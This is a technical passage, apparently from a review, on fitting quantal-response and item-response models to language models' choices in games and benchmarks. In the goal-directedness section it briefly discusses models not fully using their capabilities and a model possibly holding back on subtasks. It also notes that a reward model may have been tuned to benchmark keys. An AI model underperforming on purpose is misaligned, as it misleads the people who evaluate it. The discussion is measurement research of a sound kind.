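Let $T$ now stand for the probability that Row plays Top, and $L$ for the probability that Column plays Left. Top earns Row $u(kL-1)$ more than Bottom on average, and Left earns Column $u(1-2T)$ more than Right. The QRE is therefore the solution of

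$$T=\sigma\big(\lambda u(kL-1)\big),\qquad L=\sigma\big(\lambda u(1-2T)\big)$$

In the Nash equilibrium, both differences are zero, so Row plays Top half the time whatever $k$ is, and Column plays Left with probability $1/k$. In a QRE, a larger $k$ also makes Row play Top more often.

Foster tested six language models with $k$ set to 2, 4 and 8 and the base prize set to $10, $100 and $1,000. When they reasoned before answering, all six responded to Row's own prize, as a QRE predicts and the Nash equilibrium does not. At $k=8$ they played Top 95% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios.

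The base prize provides a direct check on a β measured per dollar. Foster did not fit a QRE, but solving the two equations for $k=8$ and an illustrative λ of 0.1 per dollar gives these predictions:

| Base prize | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 84% | 33% |
| $100 | 60% | 13% |
| $1,000 | 51% | 13% |

In the experiment, a tenfold increase in the base prize changed no language model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. A single λ per dollar could produce such stable shares only if it were low enough to make play nearly random at every prize, or high enough to keep play close to the Nash equilibrium. The responses to $k$ rule out both. The shares may have been stable partly because the prizes were hypothetical. Foster notes that multiplying hypothetical prizes does not change people's risk aversion in lotteries, while multiplying real ones increases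 it.

Measuring payoffs in multiples of the base prize would remove this problem, but a single λ would still not fit. At $k=8$, the two equations give a probability of Top of at most about 85% for any λ. As λ rises, Row responds more strongly to the large prize, but Column also becomes better at avoiding it.

The choices of GPT-6 Luna illustrate the mismatch. If each role correctly anticipates how often the other role chose each option, Luna's choices as Row imply a λ of about 11 per base prize at $k=4$ and 4.3 at $k=8$. Its choices as Column imply 0.7 and 1.3. (These are rough figures, because they combine replies to differently worded prompts.)

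Incorrect beliefs are a likely reason for the poor fit. In five of six sampled replies as Row, Qwen3.8 27B treated Column's two options as equally likely. Given that belief, Top is clearly better when $k$ is 4 or 8, so a very reliable chooser would play it almost every time. A QRE cannot represent this mistake, because in a QRE players anticipate each other correctly.

An even split can also hide choices that are not random. At $k=2$, Gemma 4 31B played Top as Row in half of its 1,440 replies with reasoning, as both equilibria predict. But it chose the option listed first in all 1,440, and Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts. A QRE fitted to the average would match that average but give the wrong choice probabilities for every individual prompt.

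### A fitted λ and a fixed rate of bluffing

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) compared λ with a much simpler predictor. The paper, a corrected version of their earlier study, covers 1,855 interactions among seven language models in a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a word-matching game, a clue-giving game and an auction. They estimated λ for the bluffing game and the prisoner's dilemma.

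In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number that is supposed to be at least as high as the secret one, and sets a threshold for challenging the opponent's claim. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 points and the accused gains 2.

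The researchers fitted λ to all claims. They then tried to predict whether players would bluff in games left out of the estimation, using rounds where the secret number was 3 or less. The simple predictor gave each language model one fixed rate of bluffing, regardless of payoffs. For comparison, predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.693.

| Language model | λ, all claims | Bluffing rate | Log loss, fixed rate | Log loss, QRE |
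|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 11% | 0.363 | 0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% | 0.605 | 0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | 0.608 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% | 0.650 | 0.691 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% | 0.620 | 0.693 |

The fixed rate did better than the QRE for all five language models. It also did at least as well as every other game-theoretic prediction, although for DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 it was statistically tied with a constant rate of two-thirds, the average in the Nash equilibrium. For most of the language models, the λ fitted to the decision whether to bluff was close to zero. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ of the five when λ was fitted to all claims, but its λ was practically zero when fitted only to the decision whether to bluff.

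These results are strong evidence against this value of λ but weaker evidence against QRE in general. The utilities used to estimate λ came from the earlier version of the study, which described the payoffs incorrectly. For instance, an unchallenged bluff of 6 counted as 8 points, although the claim could earn no more than 3. The estimate also relied on an assumption about how each player's beliefs about being challenged would change from round to round. Nobody has fitted λ to this game with the correct payoffs.

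However, better payoffs might not be enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s. In the Nash equilibrium the researchers calculated, players always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3.

The prisoner's dilemma shows more clearly how λ depends on the assumed goal. The language models that gave usable answers cooperated 85% to 99.5% of the time, yet all their λ values were zero, with upper bounds of 0.002 or less. A λ of zero normally means random choice, but these choices were far from random. The assumed utility counted the player's own points and gave little weight to future rounds, so it favoured defection in nearly every round against a cooperative opponent. A negative λ would have fitted better, but the estimation did not allow one.

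Errors in data collection can also look like a behavioural trait. Kimi K2 often used up its limit of 1,024 tokens before it answered, and the software recorded each empty reply in the prisoner's dilemma as defection, which happened in 78% of its rounds. The λ of 1.10 in the earlier version of the study therefore reflected this recording rule more than Kimi K2's choices.

Wording can change behaviour as well. In games against itself, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original instructions and 65% to 67% of the time with two more formal descriptions of the same payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time with all three. Only the original used the word "bluff", so the versions differed in more than tone. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that λ summarises choices under a particular set of payoffs and decline to interpret it as a lasting trait of a language model.

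### Planning, repetition and lapses

An analyst can model several kinds of error instead of attributing every departure from the best choice to one noise scale. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this with the Preference-Behavior Model in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They fitted it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which played three two-player games against scripted partners. In one game, players contribute to a public good; in another, they contribute to avoid a shared loss; and in the third, they draw on a common resource that can run out.

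The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the researchers did not have to guess the language model's predictions of its partner's behavior. They estimated the weights in its utility function, which cover its own earnings, the partner's earnings, the inequality between the two, and an environmental outcome. The main weights add up to one, which fixes the scale of utility so that β is identifiable.

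The probability of choosing action $a$ from the set of available actions $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are Boltzmann choice probabilities with the same β. $p_{\text{full}}$ accounts for all remaining rounds, discounting later ones, while $p_{\text{one}}$ accounts for only the current round. $\omega$ is the chance of planning for only the current round, and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a lapse, in which all actions are equally likely. Another parameter makes the language model more or less likely to repeat its previous action.

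Unlike Boltzmann noise, lapses do not become rarer as the stakes rise. With 11 possible actions and a lapse rate of 10%, the language model takes the best action at most 91% of the time, however high β is. The ceiling in the four-parameter item response model has a similar effect.

Abels and colleagues used personas to vary the language models' goals. A persona might tell the language model to care only about the environment, or to give equal weight to its own and its partner's earnings. The full model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that took the persona's intended weights as given and fitted only β, and better than one that fitted the weights but assumed almost perfect choice.

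These comparisons show that estimating both preferences and errors helps. They do not show how much the parameters for planning, repetition and lapses improve on β alone, because the model with β as its only behavioural parameter also had fixed preferences. Fitting preferences in that model would isolate the contribution of the other parameters.

The researchers also used parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another. The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a model that assumed near-perfect pursuit of the persona's goals. It always assigned higher probabilities to the observed choices, but the near-perfect model was easy to beat on this measure because it gives almost no probability to mistakes. Parameters from the game about avoiding a shared loss transferred best.

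This test transferred preferences and behavioural parameters together, so good transfer does not show that β itself is stable. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment varied from 0.42 in the common-resource game to 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the shared-loss game. Fixing this weight at 1 would have made much of the behaviour in the common-resource game look like the result of a low β. To test whether β is stable, researchers could fit preferences separately in each game and compare how well a shared β and separate βs predict new choices.

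### Letting β vary between tasks

In a user study, Ghosal and colleagues estimated what people wanted more accurately with a separate β for each type of human feedback than with a default value. Overestimating people's reliability could badly distort the inferred goals. Very noisy demonstrations could also be less informative than simple comparisons between two options. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the situation $s$ in which the person acts, but reports only limited, preliminary results.

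Applied to a benchmark, this idea can turn into item response theory under another name. Suppose language model $i$ has a rationality parameter of $\beta_i s_j$ on item $j$, where $s_j$ makes choices on that item more or less reliable for every language model. With $K$ equally bad wrong options, the log-odds of success are

$$\beta_i\,(s_j\Delta_j)-\ln K$$

If the utility gap $\Delta_j$ is unknown, the answers determine only the product $s_j\Delta_j$. This product is an item parameter, and the formula is Ramsay's quotient model, which is less flexible than the 2PL. If an experiment has fixed the gap, $s_j$ measures how far the item departs from what its payoffs predict, but $s_j$ must still be fitted separately for each item.

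With one value of $s$ per type of task, a benchmark with 1,000 items of five types would need five values instead of 1,000, and those values would also apply to new items of the same types. A function that predicts $s$ from measurable features, such as the number of steps in a problem, could cover new types as well. METR similarly uses human working time to predict difficulty.

### Inability, indifference and other goals

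A language model that chooses the better of two options only 60% of the time has $\beta\Delta=0.41$. The model may be unable to tell which option is better, or it may be able to tell but treat the difference as unimportant, in which case the utility gap Δ is small rather than β. It may also be pursuing another goal that often favours the other option. The success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

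Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest scale in the portfolio study, even though it gave the higher probability to the better investment whenever one had both a higher return and a lower risk. At temperature zero, it would have chosen the better investment in all of these pairs. Its low β at temperature 1 reflected small differences in token scores rather than an inability to rank the options. Fine-tuning on two target levels of risk aversion raised its $\kappa$ from 0.039 to 1.00 for one target and 0.72 for the other.

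In the matching-pennies experiment, choices that looked random sometimes reflected different reasons. Foster read 20 replies in which Claude Haiku 5.5 played Column. Ten chose Left because it gave the two players higher joint earnings. The other ten chose Right, in most cases because the equilibrium gave it the larger probability. An analyst who saw only the choices would find an even split and might infer a β of zero. The written reasoning suggests that the model used two different rules to break a tie, rather than being unable to compare the options, though such reasoning doesn't prove what caused a choice.

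The same experiment also tested abilities separately. In a task with no opponent, Foster told the language models to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. None could do this reliably without help. With a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points, and Gemma 4 31B's from 17.6 to 0.9. Gemma used the generator in all of these decisions. In the game, Gemma had the same tool but used it only 7% of the time at $k=4$ and $k=8$, and as Row it still played Top almost always. Gemma could therefore carry out a random strategy but usually did not, and this was not a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt never told it to randomise or to maximise its earnings.

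In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure goal-directedness, which they define as the extent to which a language model uses its capabilities to pursue a goal it has been given. They test the model's capabilities on subtasks, work out how well it should do on the full task if it used them fully, and compare that with its actual performance.

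Suppose random actions would earn 20 points on a task, and a language model's subtask results imply that it would earn 80 if it fully used its abilities. If it earns 65, it has achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement over random actions. A second model might also earn 65, but its abilities would allow no more than that. Equal scores would give the two models the same β if the analyst used the same utilities for both, even though only the second would be fully using its abilities.

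The tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across them and did not simply follow task performance. Most of the language models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their capabilities. Motivational prompts had only a moderate effect.

The method assumes that the subtasks measure everything the full task requires. If a language model can do each step but loses track when combining them, its lack of ability will look like a lack of effort. A language model that also holds back on the subtasks would cause the opposite error, because its measured abilities would be too low and it would seem to be using them fully.

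*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes the more basic objection that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether researchers infer goals from behaviour or look for them inside the system. In the prisoner's dilemma results, for example, λ depends on the goal researchers assume. If the goal is to maximise one's own points in the current round, a language model that cooperates 90% of the time seems to choose badly, and the best non-negative λ is zero. If the goal is to maximise the two players' combined points, cooperating with a cooperative opponent earns 6 points instead of 5, and the same choices give a λ of $\ln 9\approx2.2$ per point.

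The objection is strongest when nobody has told the language model what to aim for, as in these games. When a user sets a goal, it is meaningful to ask whether the language model uses its abilities to pursue that goal, and subtasks can help answer this question. A low score would still not show whether the language model was pursuing something else or nothing in particular.

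## Errors that depend on the particular model and question

Item response models and single-noise-scale models both place language models on a single scale. If all discriminations and utility gaps are positive, both predict that the language model with the higher $\theta$ or $\beta$ will do better on every item. The order of real language models may instead change from item to item, because each may do best on the kinds of question its training covered.

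### What a common order excludes

Suppose two language models attempt two four-option items many times, with these success rates:

| Language model | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 80% |

Language models A and B each average 60% across the two items, and each item averages 60% across the two language models. The 1PL therefore gives A and B the same ability and the two items the same difficulty, so it predicts 60% in all four cells. Changing an item's difficulty doesn't help, because it raises or lowers both predicted success rates on that item together. The 2PL can fit one item exactly, but only by giving the other a discrimination close to zero and predicting 60% on it for both language models.

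No pair of $\beta$ values fits these results either, if A and B share the same utilities. When $\beta$ is not negative, an option chosen more than half the time must have the highest utility. A chooses the correct option 80% of the time on item 1, and B does so on item 2, so the correct option must have the highest utility on both items. A higher $\beta$ then raises success on both, so A's $\beta$ would have to be higher than B's to fit item 1 and lower to fit item 2.

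Giving each language model its own slope would let the models' order reverse between easy and hard items. These two items are equally hard, so separate slopes would not help here.

A single right answer may be luck, so evidence of a reversal has to come from repeated attempts or groups of similar items. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, point out that OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beat o3 on the 2025 AIME maths problems but scored 6% against o3's 22% on one of their proof-writing tasks. This is only weak evidence of a reversal, because o4-mini scored 99.5% on the AIME and a slight lead at that level may not be meaningful.

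BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks, provides a clearer case. A fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 of its 5,761 items, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 3,239. Phi solved 92% of the items on adjective order, compared with DeepSeek's 56%, but only 22% of those on geometric shapes, where DeepSeek solved 56%. Both differences are at least eight times their standard error, which is too large for chance to explain, even though the researchers picked this pair as an illustration from about 900,000 pairs.

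### Adding distances between language models and items

These results come from *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, in which Luo, Jiang and colleagues fitted a latent space item response model (LSIRM). It extends the Rasch model with a two-dimensional map on which every language model and every item has a position:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(\theta_i-b_j-\lVert z_i-w_j\rVert\big)$$

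Here $z_i$ is the position of the language model, $w_j$ is the position of the item, and the last term is the distance between them. A language model does better on items close to it. The example above results when A is at the same point as item 1, B is at the same point as item 2, the two points are 1.79 units apart, and $\theta-b=1.39$ in every cell.

The fit used only whether each of 1,348 language models on a public leaderboard answered each item correctly, yet items with the same correct answer ended up close together. In a task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed separate clusters. Luo and colleagues measured how often an item's ten nearest neighbours within its task shared its correct answer, on an index where 0 means chance and 1 means that all of them did. The index was 0.96 for yes/no items, 0.89 for true/false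 items and 0.37 for items answered with a letter.

The logic task Web of Lies shows how such clusters arise. One language model solved all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer is "No". Another did the opposite. A language model would produce either pattern by giving the same answer every time, but the resulting scores of 49% and 51% look like equal ability at a moderately hard task.

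The scoring method also contributes. In a separate test with 18 language models on four benchmarks, the evaluator used the same prompt but scored answers in two ways. Items grouped more strongly by correct answer when it compared the probabilities of option labels such as "(B)" than when it compared the probabilities of the options' full text. Some of what LSIRM detects therefore comes from the scoring method rather than from a difference in knowledge.

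To test prediction, Luo and colleagues held out about a tenth of the answers given by 100 language models. Their baseline gave each language model a separate effect for each of 107 combinations of task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the log loss on the held-out answers from 0.354 to 0.332 nats, and the loss fell in all ten repetitions. Errors thus depend on the pairing of language model and item in ways that tasks and answer types do not capture. However, the baseline had no discrimination parameters, and distances in the map can partly imitate them, so differences in discrimination among items may account for some of the gain. The test also did not measure prediction for new language models or new items.

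Removing a language model's preference for certain answers from its score can greatly change its rank. In one version of the statistical model, this adjustment moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The new ranks are not necessarily more accurate. In the smaller test, a similar adjustment lowered the correlation between rankings based on labels and rankings based on the options' text from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 language models.

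### Local independence

IRT software calculates the likelihood of a response table by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers. This is correct only under local independence, which means that once ability and the item parameters are known, one answer provides no further information about another.

Overlapping items violate this assumption. Suppose a 100-item benchmark consists of ten questions, each worded in ten ways that always produce the same result. The benchmark then provides only ten independent results. If every item's difficulty equals the language model's ability, the 1PL formula gives a standard error of 0.20, but the true standard error is about 0.63.

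Analysts can look for such overlap by subtracting the predicted probability from each answer and correlating the remainders for every pair of items, a statistic called Yen's Q3. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found an average Q3 close to zero on its benchmarks. On HellaSwag and ARC, about 1% of pairs exceeded the usual warning level of 0.20, probably because of shared templates or topics. The average is not very informative, since the ability estimate absorbs whatever all the items have in common. Even 1% of pairs is not negligible, because each item in a bank of 1,000 would have about ten such partners.

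Related language models break the independence assumption too, because one may be a fine-tuned copy of another, or both may have learned the same mistake from the same web page. The standard errors of the item parameters are then too small.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) measured how correlated language models' errors remain after an IRT fit in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They used 72 language models on 14,042 MMLU questions and 451 language models on 11,994 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The errors looked strongly correlated when all questions were assigned the same difficulty. When each question had its own difficulty, most of this correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. The equal-difficulty fit resembles the strictest single-noise-scale model, so under that model, shared difficulty would probably also look like a connection between language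 models.

But difficulty parameters can hide real connections between language models' errors. If every language model in the table has learned the same false claim, the fit will classify the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's language models alone, they found almost no leftover correlation, but the correlation grew as they added language models from other developers. A question's estimated difficulty therefore depends on which language models answered it.

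Fitting extra abilities can also hide connections between language models. Jo and colleagues proved that enough unobserved variables can make any pattern of shared errors look independent. When they fitted two abilities to the MMLU-Pro data, the language models formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths. A second dimension that improves the fit may therefore reflect shared ancestry instead of a second skill.

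### Items that stronger language models miss more often

On some items, the probability of a correct answer falls as ability rises. The 2PL model can represent this with a negative discrimination, and a Boltzmann-rational model can do so with a negative utility gap.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for such items among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 language models. They fitted a four-parameter curve to each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. With a ceiling of 0, the chance of success starts at the guessing floor and falls towards zero as ability increases. This version fitted better for 874 items, about 5% of those in the analysis.

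GPT-5.4 reviewed other language models' arguments for and against each answer key, and judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. In one of them, the key was a response claiming that Japanese women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 language models, but removing it hardly changed the order of the flagged items. Even so, strong language models produced both the disagreement with the key and the verdict on it, so an error they all share would look like a mistake in the key.

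A misconception that becomes more common with ability produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key. The method flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions, whose keys experts had checked. On these six, weaker language models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel treated the six as false alarms but did not verify the keys themselves. They note that response data alone are not enough to distinguish this case from a wrong key, so someone who knows the subject has to read the question.

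When an item has negative discrimination, the 2PL lowers a language model's ability estimate for giving the keyed answer. This is sensible if the key is wrong, but if the key is right and the strong language models share a misconception, it penalises a language model for answering correctly.

Negative discrimination can also arise when an item rewards something that conflicts with the main ability, for example when a single scale combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones (the first of the three safety factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified). With few language models, chance is another possible cause. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 29, the share of the 100 most suspicious items that had wrong answer keys fell from 98% to 90%, and with seven models it was 71%.

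Wrong keys can also help identify an unusual language model. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which developers use to score other language models' responses during training, agreed with 78% of the keys that the method flagged as wrong on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar systems. Its training data may have included the keys, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Agreeing with those keys would raise its $\theta$ slightly, but $\theta$ alone would not show why.

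### Whether item parameters carry over between languages

If item parameters describe the question itself, they should stay similar in translation. Dhar and colleagues tested this on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and on 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in seven languages and six subject areas. About 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered each benchmark. The researchers fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL separately to each of the 53 resulting response tables.

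The next table gives Kendall's $W$, which measures how similar the order of the items was across languages. A value of 1 means identical orders. Unrelated orders would average 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

| Parameter | IRT model | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1PL | 0.544 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Difficulty | 2PL | 0.526 | 0.421–0.642 |
| Difficulty | 3PL | 0.519 | 0.520–0.664 |
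| Discrimination | 2PL | 0.185 | 0.134–0.319 |
| Discrimination | 3PL | 0.180 | 0.174–0.275 |
| Guessing floor | 3PL | 0.408 | 0.365–0.547 |

Difficulty estimates carry over moderately well whichever IRT model produces them, but discrimination estimates hardly do, and in at least one subject area their agreement is no better than chance.

The discriminations of MGSM problems had a correlation of only 0.10 between languages, mostly not because of estimation error. Correcting for that error would raise the correlation to roughly 0.14. When Dhar and colleagues split the language models into random halves and fitted the 2PL to each half in the same language, the two sets of discriminations had an average correlation of 0.61. Discrimination thus seems to be fairly stable for a problem in one language, but not for the same problem across languages. One possible explanation is that a maths problem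 in Telugu partly separates language models by how well they read Telugu.

Dhar and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the overall difference between languages, 48% of the MGSM items they tested and 32% of the Global MMLU items were significantly easier or harder in other languages than in English. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. On Global MMLU, it affected 21% of items in Spanish and 69% in Swahili.

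The researchers also used each IRT model to select the more informative half of a benchmark, then checked whether that half ranked new language models similarly to the whole benchmark. On Global MMLU within one language, the typical rank correlation was 1.00 for the 1PL, 0.83 for the 2PL and 0.69 for the 3PL, compared with about 0.70 for random items. When the selected items came from another language, the correlations were 0.88, 0.78 and 0.73. Selection with the 2PL and 3PL was therefore worse than with the 1PL on this benchmark, although both fitted the original answers better. On MGSM the three differed little. These results suggest that difficulty is a better basis than discrimination for selecting items, but IRT may not be needed for this, because selecting items by average accuracy worked about as well as the 1PL across languages.

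### Whether Humanity's Last Exam measures one ability

Leaderboards often report separate scores by subject, which implies that a language model can be strong in one and weak in another. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. They gave the text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 language models and kept the 29 that answered at least 95% of them. They then dropped 85 questions that none of the 29 solved and fitted a 2PL to the remaining 428.

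They concluded that the benchmark measures a single general reasoning ability. Their main evidence was a McDonald's omega of 0.998, which measures how much of the variation in total scores comes from one common factor. This value is almost meaningless here because the formula they used has no term for subject-specific factors, and with 428 items it would give 0.97 even if every item had a discrimination of only 0.3.

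Their other results are more informative. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. After allowing for the general factor, items from the same subject were no more strongly correlated than items from different subjects. Ability within each of the four largest subjects correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87, though these correlations are raised by including the subject's items in the overall estimate. These findings suggest that any subject-specific abilities are small compared with the noise. Such abilities can't be ruled out, because each of the 29 language models answered each question only once and average accuracy was only 17%.

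The items provided the most information at $\theta=-0.35$, within the range where most of the language models lay. Sharma and colleagues found that precision dropped sharply above zero, where the strongest models were. Engineering questions had the largest share of their information above zero (69%), but there were only 18 of them. The full benchmark may separate strong models better than the information curve suggests, since the 85 excluded questions are the most likely to do so. The discrimination estimates behind the curve are also very uncertain because they come from 29 respondents.

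### How much detail the data can support

An analyst who wants to allow reversals can give each language model several abilities. The multidimensional 2PL is

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(\mathbf{a}_j\cdot\boldsymbol{\theta}_i+d_j\big)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ lists the abilities, $\mathbf{a}_j$ lists how much each of them matters for the item, and $d_j$ sets how easy the item is. Two abilities are enough to fit the example of A and B. But with 170 language models and 500 items, the number of parameters rises from 670 in the 1PL and 1,170 in the ordinary 2PL to 1,840 with two abilities. LSIRM with a two-dimensional map has 2,010. (A few of these only fix the scale or the orientation of the axes.)

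Large leaderboards can provide enough data for this. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses 4,272 language models on 13,232 MMLU questions, and fits the 56 subjects jointly so that they share information. With fewer language models, deciding in advance which ability each item depends on helps, because each item then needs only one discrimination again. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) does this for HarmBench, with one ability each for standard, contextual and copyright requests. It selects this version over one with seven abilities for its simplicity.

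Fitting each subject separately is easier, but each estimate then uses fewer items. Splitting a benchmark into eight equal parts makes the standard error of each ability about 2.8 times as large. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that separate fits lose no information about the item parameters if every item depends on only one ability. If the score on a question about harmful requests also depends on truthfulness, the ability estimate for that benchmark will mix the two abilities.

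When the cause of a reversal is known, it may be possible to deal with it directly. If a language model answers "Yes" to everything, the response model can include one extra parameter for that tendency, or the benchmark can report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No", and neither method requires a map of 5,761 items.

There is also a good case for summarizing each language model with a single ability. Land and Bikel hid 10% of the answers in their data, which ranged from maths to safety, and predicted them using one ability per model and a four-parameter curve per item. The log loss was 0.271 nats, compared with 0.339 using only each item's average success rate and 0.427 using one success rate for all answers. When they estimated abilities separately for different parts of the data, the abilities of a system built to score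 responses typically differed from that system's average by only 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations.

Rankings can be similarly robust. On BBH, adding a separate effect for every combination of task and correct answer produced a ranking that correlated at 0.98 with the original LSIRM ranking, and half of the 1,348 language models moved by 31 places or fewer. A single ability is therefore reasonable for broad comparisons but poor for choosing a language model for a specific job. Accuracy on the relevant task is a better guide for that choice. For example, DeepSeek leads Phi by 34 percentage points at identifying geometric shapes, although their totals are nearly equal.
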